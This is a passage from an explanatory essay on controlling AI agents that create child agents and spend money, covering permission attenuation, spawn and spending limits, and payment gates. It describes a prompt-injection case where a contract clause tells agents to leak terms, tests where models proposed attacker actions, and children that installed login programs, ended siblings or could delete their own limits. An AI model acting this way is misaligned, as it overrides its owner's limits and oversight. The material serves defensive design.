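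The system can then ask the payment service about that particular attempt, using an identifier sent with the original request. KedgeFlow changes "Unknown" to "Committed" only when the answer matches the attempt, and the query itself never sends anything again. An answer of "no such payment" needs more care, because a delayed request may still arrive. He and Yu therefore require protection against late effects before anyone issues a new approval. If the payment service recognises the identifier and ignores repeats, a retry is safe and most of the difficulty disappears. Otherwise the outcome may stay unknown indefinitely, and the owner has to decide what to do about the missing $20. (KedgeFlow's tests used a simulated target, and its recovery from crashes is incomplete.)

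A log is useful after a crash only if the relevant entry was written before it. KedgeFlow records the intended action in the same step that uses up the allowance, so a crash between approval and payment still leaves a record. Sharma and Shah require the system to record every decision before the agent gets another turn.

They also set out six enforcement principles, which cover most of the sequence so far:

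1. Deny any tool that can change something unless the agent has explicit permission to use it.
2. Limit each permission in scope and time, and make it revocable.
3. Send every tool call through the gate, and enforce this with operating-system and network controls rather than "by convention".
4. Give each decision a reason code that the same inputs will always reproduce, and log it.
5. Filter sensitive data from a tool's output before it leaves the system.
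6. Prefer to deny side effects when the policy engine or the log is unavailable.

The last of these is the most disruptive to follow, because a full disk on the logging server could then stop every agent in the company from doing anything important.

### The case for failing open

Gates fail for ordinary reasons, and when a fail-closed gate fails, it can stop healthy systems from working. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes how a misconfigured policy gate brought down a Kubernetes cluster that many teams used to test their applications. Google Cloud warns that a badly configured third-party webhook could block changes to the system components its service manages. According to Cisco, a single failed webhook request can keep such components from starting, and the failure can then spread to the whole cluster.

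A gate can prevent its own repair. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that admits only programs with a certain label, which its own program lacks. If the machine running one copy fails, the webhook, still running elsewhere, rejects the replacement. Two gates that check each other's programs cannot restart if both are down at the same time.

One risk of failing closed is that an operator may hurriedly remove the check altogether. Kyverno's *API Server Blocked* covers the case where every copy of the Kyverno policy gate is down and its policies fail closed. The cluster appears broken, and the documented solution is to delete the gate's registration, which lets requests through unchecked until the gate recovers.

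Failing open is worthwhile if it costs less than failing closed. Let *p* be the share of requests during an outage that a working gate would have refused, *L* the average loss from permitting one of them, and *D* the average cost of refusing a legitimate one. On average, failing open costs *pL* per request and failing closed costs (1 − *p*)*D*. If one request in a hundred is bad and delaying a legitimate one costs the bookshop $1, failing open is cheaper as long as a wrong permit costs less than $99. A wrongly permitted price lookup may well cost less than that. *Reason Less, Verify More* is one project whose gates for agents fail open.

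It is much harder to defend for spawning, where *L* covers whatever the child and its own children do later. *p* may also be higher when the gate is down, because someone with a bad request has a reason to wait for an outage or cause one.

Kubernetes does recommend failing open for webhooks that edit requests before they take effect, for instance by filling in a missing setting, as long as a second check examines the final version. The bookshop could do the same with a component that picks the cheapest suitable server for a new helper. If that component fails, the request can continue without its suggestion, because the fail-closed gate behind it will refuse the request if the price is missing.

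Operators can also make outages rarer and smaller. Kyverno suggests running three copies of its gate. Kubernetes advises short time limits, a narrow choice of which requests to check, and an exemption for the gate's own programs. It also suggests that a webhook that edits requests should first run in a test area with "Ignore" set, so that configuration mistakes do no damage. An owner testing a spawning gate this way would want to use agents with no real money.

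### Which requests should a broken gate refuse?

The sensible default depends on what happens if the action doesn't take place. Starting a child agent an hour late usually loses an hour, but an agent stopped an hour late can keep spending and creating more agents during that time.

| Request | If the gate is broken | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start a child | Refuse | It adds a new actor, and it can usually wait |
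| Send money to a child | Refuse | The owner may not be able to get it back |
| Stop a child or revoke its grant | Carry it out if it comes from the owner | Waiting leaves the child free to act |
| Renew a server that essential work depends on | Pay from a capped reserve set aside earlier | Refusing could destroy the work |

Sharma and Shah's sixth principle doesn't distinguish stopping an agent from other side effects, so on a literal reading, a failure of the policy engine would also block stop requests. A better design gives stop requests their own route, which needs neither the ledger nor the full rule set. That route must still verify who is asking, or anyone could stop an agent. Sharma and Shah also list the clean-up steps: cancel pending tool calls, revoke credentials, close sessions, write a final record, and plan for any calls that can't be cancelled. Most of this can happen after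 the stop.

Claude Code makes the same distinction on a small scale. A "Stop" hook runs when the model is about to finish and can make it keep working. If this hook fails, the model can stop even if `onFailure` is set to "block", because, according to Anthropic, the model can't repair a hook that won't run. But when a hook on switching models times out, the switch doesn't happen.

Renewal payments are harder because refusing one can do more than delay the work. Suppose another of the owner's agents takes online orders for a shop from a rented server. The $12 rent is due at midnight and the ledger is down. If the gate refuses, the shop loses its orders, and perhaps the data on the server. Kubernetes has a similar problem with "leases", which its components must keep renewing to hold their roles. D2iQ's *If a DKP 2 2 cluster stuck due to too tight validatingwebhookconfigurations* describes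 a webhook so restrictive that a controller couldn't renew its lease, and the cluster couldn't recover until an administrator removed the webhook. Kubernetes therefore advises operators not to put checks on its machines' leases unless they're confident the checks won't endanger the cluster.

The owner could solve the midnight problem by writing a separate rule in advance that lets the gate renew this server once, at this price, from $12 kept in a reserve with its own record. Letting every payment through while the ledger is down would also solve it, but would create a worse problem. Under the separate rule, if the reserve's record is available, every condition is true and the gate permits the payment without failing open. If that record is down as well, the gate refuses. Asking for renewal a week early would help even more, because the owner would have time to fix the ledger or pay the rent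 herself.

The owner has to decide which work is essential when she issues the grant, because any child could later claim that its work is essential in order to keep running. If the record of revoked grants is also down, a payment from the reserve might keep a child running after the owner has tried to revoke it. Treating the server and the agent separately helps, because paying the rent preserves the orders and the data, and the owner can still use the stop route to shut down the agent.

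## What rules should govern the creation of a child agent?

Recent proposals for governing child agents mostly start from attenuation, the rule that a child's permissions may be narrower than its parent's but never wider. For example, a bookshop's stock agent may be allowed to read the stock list, look up prices and order books. It can let a child agent that finds prices read the stock list, but not the payroll, which it can't read itself.

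Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a follow-up to their earlier paper, write the rule as four conditions. For a child *c* and its parent *p*:

- permissions(*c*) ⊆ permissions(*p*)
- scope(*c*) ⊆ scope(*p*)
- budget(*c*) ≤ remaining budget(*p*)
- expiry(*c*) ≤ expiry(*p*)

The sign ⊆ means everything on the left is also on the right. Permissions are kinds of action, such as reading or ordering, and scope is what those actions apply to, such as the second-hand titles. If every child stays within its parent's limits, a grandchild stays within its grandparent's too, and so on up to the root grant. The gate therefore only has to compare each new child with its parent.

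A program can't reliably determine from the wording of two scopes whether one contains the other. In Sharma and Shah's example, "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records". Somebody therefore has to define in advance which scopes contain which. If the gate can't determine whether the parent's scope contains the child's, it refuses the request.

The expiry condition matters most when a child is out of contact, because a revocation may take a while to reach it. Sharma and Shah therefore recommend short-lived grants for risky work. Their paper is a proposal and reports no tests.

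A drawback of attenuation is that a parent must hold every permission that any of its descendants will need, which gives owners a reason to write broad root grants. Sharma and Shah's alternative is a separate grant from someone with the authority to give it. If the price-finder needs a trade database that the stock agent can't use, the owner has to grant that access herself.

### Purpose and destination

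Limits on a child agent's permissions and scope do not specify where it may send data. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a confidential contract and starts a child to format the summary. A malicious clause in the contract tells any agent that reads it to send the restrictive terms to an outside web address. The child has to send its work somewhere, so a rule that lets it transmit data without limiting the destination would not prevent the leak.

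A grant in DelegateGuard lists a purpose, the labels of the data the agent may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and a remaining depth, which is the number of further generations allowed below the agent. A child's purpose must fall within its parent's. Its labels, operations and destinations must be subsets of its parent's, and its remaining depth must be strictly smaller. An agent with a remaining depth of zero can't create children, so every chain of agents eventually ends.

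In the contract example, the parent may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and may send data to the user or to an internal destination. The parent allows the formatter only to transform and transmit, and to send data only to the user. If the parent asked for a formatter that could also reach the outside address, DelegateGuard would refuse to create it, so that formatter would never process the malicious clause.

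Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two small open models as children that had read malicious instructions. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 of 45 trials and the other in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every proposal. Since all of these proposals went beyond the grants, the result mainly confirms that the code follows its rules. A more informative experiment left DelegateGuard unchanged and varied the root grant. Adding a single outside destination for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through. Each child still had no more authority than its parent, but attenuation does not correct mistakes in the root grant.

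Destination rules also fail when a permitted destination is public. In one test task, secrets leaked through code review comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a gate that ignores both the content and the amount of data cannot prevent this, because it cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret. Public destinations therefore need a separate content check. The researchers' prototype also lacks expiry times, which an operator would have to add.

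### Checking every link

Comparing a child with its parent at creation isn't enough if somebody later revokes the parent's grant, or if the child presents a forged one. AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe, handles this with signed tokens that each permit one kind of action on one resource. If a parent's token has action *a*, resource *r*, call budget *b*, expiry *e* and remaining depth *d*, a token that it passes to a child must satisfy:

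*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The first two conditions are stricter than a subset rule. For example, a stock agent with a token for the whole stock list couldn't convert it into a token for just the second-hand shelf. It could narrow the child's access only by passing on fewer tokens.

When a grandchild uses its token, AgentCap checks each link from the grandchild up to the root. It verifies the signature of the agent that delegated, compares the token with a record of the parent's limits at the time of delegation, and checks for revocation. At the root, it verifies that the policy engine signed the original token. If any link fails, AgentCap rejects the call. It repeats the whole check on each use, so a token stops working once anyone revokes a token above it in the chain. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, which is negligible compared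 with the time a model takes to answer.

The policy also states which types of agent may delegate to which. The sample rule lets a supervisor delegate to a worker, to a maximum depth of three. Each token belongs to one agent in one session, so an unrelated agent that obtains it can't use it. In controlled tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it elsewhere. This is a modest test because there were few attempts and the system's own developers wrote them.

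### A ceiling set by the data's owner

In both DelegateGuard and AgentCap, the parent chooses how much of its authority to pass on. That works well when one person owns the agents and everything they use, but less well when the data belongs to another company, which may trust the parent without knowing anything about its children.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, propose that the data's owner should set a ceiling on every child, which the parent can't raise. The child's scope must then fit within both limits:

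scope(*c*) ⊆ scope(*p*) ∩ ceiling

The sign ∩ means what the two have in common. Lee and Lee's example is a certificate of origin, a trade document stating where goods come from. It contains public facts such as the country of origin, commercial figures such as the declared value, and the identities of the companies involved. The owner lets a customer's agent read the public facts and the commercial figures for customs clearance, but limits that agent's children to the public facts.

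Under these rules, a child may run if it checks the customs code but not if it looks up the buyer. Ordinary attenuation would also refuse the buyer lookup, because the parent can't read identities in clear. The ceiling is needed to stop a child from reading the declared value. The parent may read that figure, so attenuation alone would let it pass on the permission, but the owner has ruled that out.

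One objection is that the owner can't know how another company will organise its agents. Lee and Lee reply that the owner only needs to know which fields are sensitive and how many hand-overs are acceptable. They suggest a default of public facts only, the same purpose and one generation of children. The gate would work out a child's generation by counting the signatures between the child and the root, instead of relying on a number the child supplied.

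A more serious weakness is that a parent can copy the declared value into its child's instructions, because the ceiling controls what the child can request from the owner's gate but not what its parent tells it. The design also needs the owner's gate to be available for every action. Lee and Lee haven't evaluated this part of their system.

### Why attenuation does not limit numbers

A parent can obey every rule so far and still create a thousand children. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists delegation chains with no depth limit as a separate threat from children that exceed their parent's authority, with a separate cause.

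Suppose every agent starts *b* children, and this continues for *d* generations below the root. The number of agents is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1), for *b* greater than 1.

If each agent creates three children for four generations, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. Even if no agent's grant is wider than the root's, a limit of ten emails an hour that applies to each agent separately lets the tree send 1,210 an hour. As written, AgentCap's condition on call budgets has the same gap, because it compares each child's budget with its parent's but doesn't add the children's budgets together. Sharma and Shah require the combined budgets of children running at the same time to fit within what the parent has left. That works for money and calls, but it doesn't limit how many agents the owner has to keep track of.

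An owner needs a limit on depth, a limit on children per parent and a limit on the total alive, because each prevents something that the other two allow:

- **Depth.** The bookshop's rule that the stock agent may have one helper at a time doesn't stop the helper from starting a helper of its own. With three children per agent and no depth limit, ten generations below the root bring the total to 88,573 agents. A limit on the total alive would prevent that, but it would still allow a long single chain, in which the last agent works from instructions that many other agents have rewritten.
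- **Children per parent.** With a depth limit of one and no limit on width, the stock agent could start a thousand helpers directly. A limit on the total would stop it sooner, but one busy parent could still take every place and leave none for the rest.
- **Total alive.** Depth and width limits do imply a maximum, but it rises quickly. Allowing four children instead of three and five generations instead of four raises it from 121 to 1,365. An owner who can supervise ten agents should set the limit at ten.

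If each helper lasts a minute, a limit of ten alive at a time still permits 14,400 in a day, so the owner also needs a limit on the number started. The gate has to keep all these counts, since a parent may know only about its own children. As with the ledger, the gate must check for a free place and reserve it in a single step.

The Morris worm is an early example of what can happen when a self-copying program enforces its own population limit. On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student, began breaking into computers on the internet, and each copy tried to infect more. The internet then connected over 60,000 machines, according to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991). Morris didn't want several copies on one computer, because they would slow it down and make the worm easier to notice. The worm therefore checked each computer for an existing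 copy and normally moved on if it found one.

Morris worried that people would protect their computers by programming them to report falsely that they were already infected. So he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response. But he underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. A computer that gave that response 70 times would get ten extra copies, each of which would contact other computers. Infected machines became overloaded, and restarting them helped for only a few minutes.

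In effect, Morris accepted wrong permits to avoid false denials. He had little choice if the worm was to spread, since its only source of information was a computer whose owner wanted to keep it out. A gate that counts agents from its own records doesn't depend on answers from a computer like that, so there is no reason to make it ignore its count one time in seven.

### What a child inherits from its parent's memory

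Besides permissions, a child usually receives text, such as instructions, notes or its parent's conversation. Attenuation, which limits a child to a subset of what its parent has, gives little protection here, because even a complete copy of the parent's memory satisfies that rule. If the parent has read a malicious instruction, the copy passes it to the child.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied this problem in OpenClaw. They define three invariants, which are conditions that should hold at all times:

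1. **Termination scope.** An agent may end another only if it has permission to end agents and is either the other's direct parent or the root agent.
2. **Memory isolation.** A child may have only the memory that its inheritance setting allows, which can be all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none.
3. **Resource access control.** A child may use only the tools and services assigned to its role.

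They ran OpenClaw version 3.13 in an isolated container, with mostly default settings and the command line enabled. They found four violations.

| Violation | Invariant broken | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted memory inheritance | Memory isolation | A child created to tell jokes about history followed an unrelated rule that the user had given only to its parent |
| Out-of-date memory | Memory isolation, extended to changes after creation | The main agent's record still listed a shared file as safe after a child had changed it |
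| No limit on tools by role | Resource access control | A child ran a program and set it to start at login, which its original task didn't require |
| Termination of a sibling | Termination scope | One child ended another that was still working |

The four violations make each other worse. If each new child gets a full copy of its parent's memory, one malicious instruction in the root agent's memory reaches all 120 descendants in the 121-agent tree. Broad access to tools lets them act on it. Removing the instruction from the root doesn't remove it from existing children, and a compromised child may be able to shut down the sibling meant to monitor it.

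By default, OpenClaw did not give child agents the tool for starting further agents, which looks like a depth limit of one. Such a limit holds only if no other tool can start an agent, and the children in these tests also had a command line.

Cai and colleagues then repeated the tests with models from five more vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the main violations. They conclude that the weaknesses belong to the framework and that switching models does not meaningfully improve security. The first conclusion is well supported, since the framework did not block the actions no matter which model requested them. The second goes further than the evidence, because the tests were proofs of concept, which show that a violation can happen, and the paper gives no failure rates. A model that misbehaved once in a hundred attempts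 would count the same as one that misbehaved every time.

They also examined two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. Both create children only for specific tasks and don't support children with a continuing conversation of their own.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes and Agent Zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory at creation** | Full copy of the parent's | Role instructions and whatever the parent includes |
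| **Corrections after creation** | Don't reach the child | Don't reach the child |
| **Tools restricted by role** | No | No, though the violation is harder to exploit |
| **Ending a sibling** | Possible | Not applicable |

The violation is harder to exploit in Hermes partly because Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute most of the difference to missing features, not to deliberate security design, so a later version of Hermes that added continuing conversations could introduce violations it now lacks.

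Their main proposed defence is a registry that acts as a default-deny gate. When a parent creates a child, it registers the permissions and tools for the child's role, and it can't grant any that it lacks itself. The gate checks each of the child's later actions against this entry. An agent's permission to end others covers only its own children. Nobody can change an entry after registration, so a malicious instruction can't widen it. But the owner can't narrow a running child's entry either, and would have to end the child and start another.

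The registry doesn't cover memory, so Cai and colleagues propose two further measures. The first is to label parts of the parent's memory by sensitivity and copy only those the child's role allows it to see. The second is a shared log of corrections and withdrawals, which the child checks before relying on anything it inherited. They argue case by case that these defences would have stopped their demonstrations, but they don't report testing them. The labels would have to be accurate, and a malicious instruction might be in a part of memory that the child needs. The child's model might also ignore a correction in the log, so Cai and colleagues suggest having the framework enforce the check.

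For a simple task like the price-finder's, it may be enough to give the child a short task description and named files, and none of the parent's conversation. The parent could still repeat a malicious instruction in the description it writes, so this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### An example rule set

pkg.go.dev's *spawn* (2026) documents a published software package that stores limits of this kind. Only the operator can grant the right to create temporary agents, and no agent can create any without a grant. A grant can limit how many run at once, how many are ever started, their types, their lifetimes, and the memory and processing power each may use. The package does not enforce these limits, so other code has to.

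Its treatment of missing values is a weakness. The operator must set how many child agents can run at once, but if she leaves out the total, the lifetime or the list of types, that limit doesn't apply, so she may permit more than she realises. A default-deny gate should refuse when a limit is missing.

Suppose the bookshop's stock agent has a root grant that lasts until the end of the month, with a remaining depth of one. The owner allows one live helper per agent, two live agents in total (including the stock agent) and 30 new helpers a month. The company that sells the price data lets helpers see prices but not the names of past buyers.

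At 9 a.m. the stock agent asks to start the price-finder with $20 to look up 400 titles by 6 p.m., and the gate permits it. At 11 a.m. the price-finder is running late and asks to start a second price-finder with $8 to take over 200 of the titles until 5 p.m.

| Condition | Stock agent asks for a price-finder | Price-finder asks for another |
|---|---|---|
| Every grant from the parent up to the root is valid | True | True |
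| The owner allows this type of helper | True | True |
| Permissions are a subset of the parent's | True: read titles, look up prices | True: the same two |
| Scope is a subset of the parent's | True: 400 titles from the stock list | True: 200 of the 400 |
| Purpose is within the parent's | True: pricing, as part of managing stock | True: pricing |
| Destinations are a subset of the parent's | True: price database and stock agent | True: the same two |
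| Access is within the data seller's ceiling | True: prices only | True: prices only |
| Expiry is no later than the parent's | True: 6 p.m. today, before the end of the month | True: 5 p.m., before 6 p.m. |
| The child inherits only its task description and title list | True | True |
| The parent's remaining depth is at least 1, and the child's is smaller | True: 1, and the child gets 0 | **False: the parent has 0** |
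| The parent has no other live helper | True | True |
| Fewer than two agents are alive | True: one | **False: two** |
| Fewer than 30 helpers have started this month | True: 11 | True: 12 |
| The money passes the spending rules | True | True |
| **Decision** | **Permit** | **Refuse** |

The second request is reasonable and satisfies every attenuation condition. A gate that checked only those conditions would permit it, and could then permit the same request from the second price-finder, and so on. Here the request is refused because two other conditions are false, and either one would be enough.

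The owner may decide she wants her prices sooner. She could raise the depth limit to two and the total to three, which would let the price-finder start its own helper. Or she could keep the depth limit as it is, raise the total to three and allow the stock agent two helpers. Both options allow the same number of agents, but the second keeps both helpers directly below the grant she wrote herself.

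## What rules should govern spending and the funding of children?

A spending limit on each agent doesn't limit the total once agents can create more agents. Suppose the bookshop owner lets every agent spend $10 a day. If each agent creates three children, after four generations the first agent has grown into a tree of 121 agents, which can spend $1,210 a day without any agent exceeding its limit. The rule also gives agents a reason to create children, because an agent that has spent its $10 can get another $10 by starting a child.

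The same fault appears when each payee has its own limit. Dakota, a payments provider, lets customers limit what an agent may send to each payee. Adding a payee would therefore raise the total the agent may send, even if nobody changed an existing limit. To prevent this, Dakota allows a new payee only if the rule also caps the total across all payees. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because none of the new payee's limit has been used.

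A single pool of $100 for the whole tree would limit total spending, but one faulty child could spend it all before the others had bought anything.

### Lending part of a budget

Under a lent budget, a parent funds a child from its own allowance. If the parent has *A* left and wants to lend *a*, the gate permits the loan only if *a* ≤ *A*. It then reduces the parent's allowance to *A* − *a* and sets the child's to *a*. The children's allowances together therefore can't exceed what the parent had to lend. Because loans add no money, the whole tree can't spend more than the root budget, and developers can prove this before any agent runs.

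In an example with the same 121 agents, the root has a budget of $100, and each parent keeps a tenth of what it receives and lends three tenths to each of its three children.

| Generation | Agents | Each receives | Each keeps | The generation can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1 | $100.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | 3 | $30.00 | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| 2 | 9 | $9.00 | $0.90 | $8.10 |
| 3 | 27 | $2.70 | $0.27 | $7.29 |
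| 4 | 81 | $0.81 | $0.81 | $65.61 |
| **Total** | **121** | | | **$100.00** |

The last generation gets 81 cents per agent, which may not buy anything useful. Lending therefore discourages very large trees, and the owner can discourage them further by requiring every agent to keep a minimum amount for itself after lending. With a $5 minimum, $100 supports at most 20 agents at a time. Without a minimum, an agent could still start children that need no money, so the limits on the number of agents remain necessary.

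When a child finishes, its unspent money goes back to its parent. If the price-finder spends $12 of its $20, the stock agent gets $8 back. The ledger should wait until the child's outstanding payments have settled, or it may return money that a seller is about to collect.

If an allowance renews, the gate should count the full amount when the loan begins. For example, if the stock agent has $100 for the month and lends the price-finder $10 a day for 30 days, it has promised $300, so the gate would refuse the loan.

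This works best when the loan is an entry in the owner's ledger and the money stays in her account. If the stock agent sends the $20 to the price-finder's own wallet, the owner still can't lose more than $100, but she can't be sure of getting the unspent money back.

### Two requests at once

A lent budget, like any other limit, can be enforced only if the ledger checks the balance and subtracts the payment in a single step. If the stock agent has $40 left and two of its tools each request a $30 payment at almost the same moment, a ledger that checks both requests before subtracting either payment will approve both, and the agent will overspend by $20.

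| Step | Check first, subtract later | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The gate reads $40 and permits it | The gate reserves $30, leaving $10 available |
| Second request | The gate still reads $40 and permits it | The gate finds $10 available and refuses it |
| Money paid | $60 | $30 |
| Balance the ledger may show | $10 | $10 |

The last row shows the worst part of the failure. If each payment's code subtracts $30 from the $40 it read earlier and saves the result, the ledger shows $10 left when the agent has overspent by $20. The gate would then permit another $10 of spending.

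Engineers call the method in the right-hand column atomic reservation. The ledger sets the money aside until the payment either succeeds or definitely fails. Some systems release reservations automatically after a few minutes, but this fails open because the seller may already have the money.

Reservations also help when the price isn't known in advance. A call to a language model, for instance, costs more if the reply is long. The gate can reserve the most that the call could cost, then release whatever wasn't spent. This causes some false denials, because the gate may refuse other purchases while it holds money that the call won't end up using.

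Payments scheduled for later need reservations too. Dakota reserves money for each one from the budget for the period when the payment is due. If the gate didn't count a payment until it was due, the agent could promise the same money to several sellers.

### Ten payments of $9

Suppose the owner wants to approve any payment above $50, and the stock agent makes ten payments of $9. All ten pass through the gate without her approval, for a total of $90. The agent may just be buying ten cheap books, with no intent to avoid her.

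The gate can prevent this by applying the threshold to a running total. It requires the owner's approval for any payment that would bring the amount the agents have spent that day without approval above $50. Five payments of $9 come to $45 and pass, but a sixth would bring the total to $54, so it needs approval. The total has to cover the whole tree, or ten children could each make a $9 payment without approval. It also has to cover all recipients, since one seller may have several accounts.

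If a $50 daily limit resets at midnight, the agents can spend $50 at 11:59 p.m. and another $50 two minutes later. The gate can prevent this by adding up spending over the previous 24 hours at each request, but the ledger must then record the time of every payment.

An agent could still spend $9 every day, or $270 in 30 days. Only a limit over a longer period would prevent that. Circle, which provides wallets for agents, lets owners set limits per transaction, day, week and month, and requires each limit to be at least as large as the one before. Its example uses $100, $500, $2,000 and $5,000. An agent that spent $500 every day would reach the weekly limit after four days. A weekly limit of $3,500 or more would have no effect, because the daily limit already caps weekly spending at $3,500.

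### What each rule catches

Most spending rules reduce to a few conditions. In the table, *a* is the payment, *A* is the money available after reservations, and a total over a period includes everything the tree has paid or reserved in that period.

| Rule | Condition | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per payment | *a* is within the limit | One very large mistake | Many small payments |
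| Hourly limit | The hour's total plus *a* is within the limit | An agent stuck in a loop | A slow loss |
| Daily or monthly limit | The period's total plus *a* is within the limit | A slow loss | A fast loss that fits within the limit |
| Minimum reserve | *A* − *a* is at least the reserve | Spending the rent on something else | Waste of everything above the reserve |
| Approved recipients | The recipient is on the owner's list | Payments to strangers and wrong addresses | Overpaying an approved seller |
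| Expiry | The grant is still valid | Use of a leftover permission after the task ends | Anything before that date |
| Human approval | The unapproved total plus *a* is within the threshold, or the owner has approved this exact payment | Unusual spending that a fixed rule can't judge | Payments the owner approves by mistake |

The gate permits a payment only if every condition is true. It needs both an hourly and a monthly limit, because an agent with only a monthly limit could lose the month's money in a minute, and an agent with only an hourly limit could lose the full hourly amount every hour.

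If a parent lends money to a child and the money stays in the owner's ledger, the gate should count it towards the spending totals only when the child pays somebody, because counting the loan as well would count the same dollars twice. If the money goes to the child's own wallet, the gate should count it immediately, since later purchases may not pass through the gate. The minimum reserve applies in both cases, so a parent can't lend money it needs for its own rent.

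Refunds can also make a total wrong. If a seller returns $9, the ledger should restore $9 to the budget. But if the ledger treated any incoming money as a refund, a child could increase the tree's budget by sending its parent money it had earned elsewhere. The ledger should therefore match each refund to an earlier payment and restore no more than the amount of that payment.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

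In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde mistakenly gave a stranger tokens worth roughly $450,000 instead of about $300. Its creator, the software engineer Nik Pash, described the loss in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. He had told the agent to have fun and given it a wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading services.

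Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name without being asked. They gave its wallet 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, and directed trading fees to it. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them to people who begged for money online.

Then its session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new session, and the agent caught up by reading its old conversations. It learned about its habit of giving tokens away but not about the 52 million it already owned. When someone asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency, worth about $320 in total) to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 worth of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

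OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, values the transfer at $441,000 and attributes it to a misinterpreted request. Pash gives a more convincing explanation, that the agent understood the request well enough but miscounted its own money. He first suspected prompt injection but concluded that there had been none.

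A limit of $500 per payment would have stopped this transfer and still allowed the intended gift, but only if it covered every kind of asset in the wallet. A $500 limit on SOL alone wouldn't have applied to Lobstar tokens, which the owner had not expected the agent to hold. A default-deny gate would refuse to send any asset that the rules don't cover.

Obscure tokens are hard to value, and the estimates here varied widely. SolanaFloor, a news site, reports that the recipient sold the tokens for about $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers, and that the same number later had a market value of almost $550,000. Both figures are far above $500, so a rough price would have been enough. If the gate can't get a price, it should treat the amount as unknown and refuse.

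Other rules would have worked less well. Requiring approval above $500 would have given Pash a chance to notice the mistake. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer, but it would also have stopped every other gift to a stranger, and Pash enjoyed those gifts. A minimum reserve of tokens would have prevented the agent from sending everything, though it might still have sent far too much. Pash never lent the tokens, so a lent budget of $50,000 would have helped only if the ledger had counted them anyway.

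Pash recommends checking the balance before and after a transaction. The advice is sound, but a forgetful agent may also forget to check. A ledger outside the agent would have recorded that the agent bought about 35,000 tokens, not 52 million.

### Who enforces the limits?

The same $500 limit offers different protection depending on where the check runs.

| Where the check runs | Who can change the limit? | What does the check cover? |
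|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Anyone who can edit the program, which may include the agent | Payments made through that program |
| A wallet provider | The owner, through the provider's settings | Payments from that wallet |
| A smart contract | The owner, by signing a new permission | Payments drawn through the contract |
| A payment network's signed mandate | The owner, by signing a new mandate | Purchases from sellers that use the protocol |

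Automaton, the self-funding agent from Conway Research, is an example of the first arrangement. Its README includes no payment limit or minimum reserve. A developer could add both, but the agent could remove them because it can edit its own code and holds its own key.

#### Wallet providers

A wallet provider can keep the key away from the agent, so that every payment needs the provider's signature. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Coinbase promises limits per session and per transaction, and says the agent's model never sees the key. Coinbase checks these limits before each transaction and also screens transfers against US sanctions lists.

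Coinbase offers agent wallets with different permissions. In one, agents can pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for payments between programs. Only the owner can send money to arbitrary addresses, add funds or change the agent's limits, using the wallet's own interface. A parent with this wallet couldn't transfer money directly to a child, but it might still be able to pay a child that sold it a service over x402, so a rule about funding children would also need a list of approved sellers. Coinbase's Agentic Wallet CLI, which agents operate by typed commands, lets them send money and trade tokens.

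A spending limit per session may have the same weakness as a limit per agent, because ten sessions would get ten allowances if each new session gets its own. An owner whose agents can start sessions, or start children that have their own sessions, also needs a daily limit on total spending across all of them.

Developers who want finer control can use Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* to list permitted recipients, limit amounts and restrict which smart contracts a wallet may use. Circle also offers recipient lists, which cover both transfers and "approvals" (permissions for another address to withdraw money later). A gate that checked only transfers could miss money leaving through an approval.

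Changing an agent's spending rules carries risks. Circle confirms a new limit with a one-time code emailed to the address connected to the agent's session, which protects the owner only if the agent can't read that mailbox. To edit an existing recipient list, the owner has to reset her rules on the blockchain it applies to and then re-enter the ones she wants to keep. It would be safer to stop the agent from spending until she has finished. Circle's spending rules also don't work on test networks, so she can't try them out without using real money. Cobo, another provider, fixes an agent's spending limits once its "pact" with the owner begins, which prevents both hurried changes and quick corrections.

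#### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain. Coinbase's *Spend Permissions* describes one that lets an owner name a spender and limit which token it can spend, how much, and over what period. The owner signs the permission once, and the contract checks each withdrawal. Blockchains process transactions in a definite order, so two $30 withdrawals can't both draw on the same $40 allowance.

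Copying Coinbase's sample values would be a mistake. In its example, the allowance renews every 86,400 seconds (one day), and the permission expires 281,474,976,710,655 seconds after the start of 1970. That is almost nine million years away, so the permission effectively never expires. The daily renewal also has the midnight problem, because an agent can use one day's allowance just before the reset and the next day's just after it.

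The contract measures spending in tokens, so if a token doubles in price, the limit doubles in dollars. It also cannot check whether a payment was for book prices or something else.
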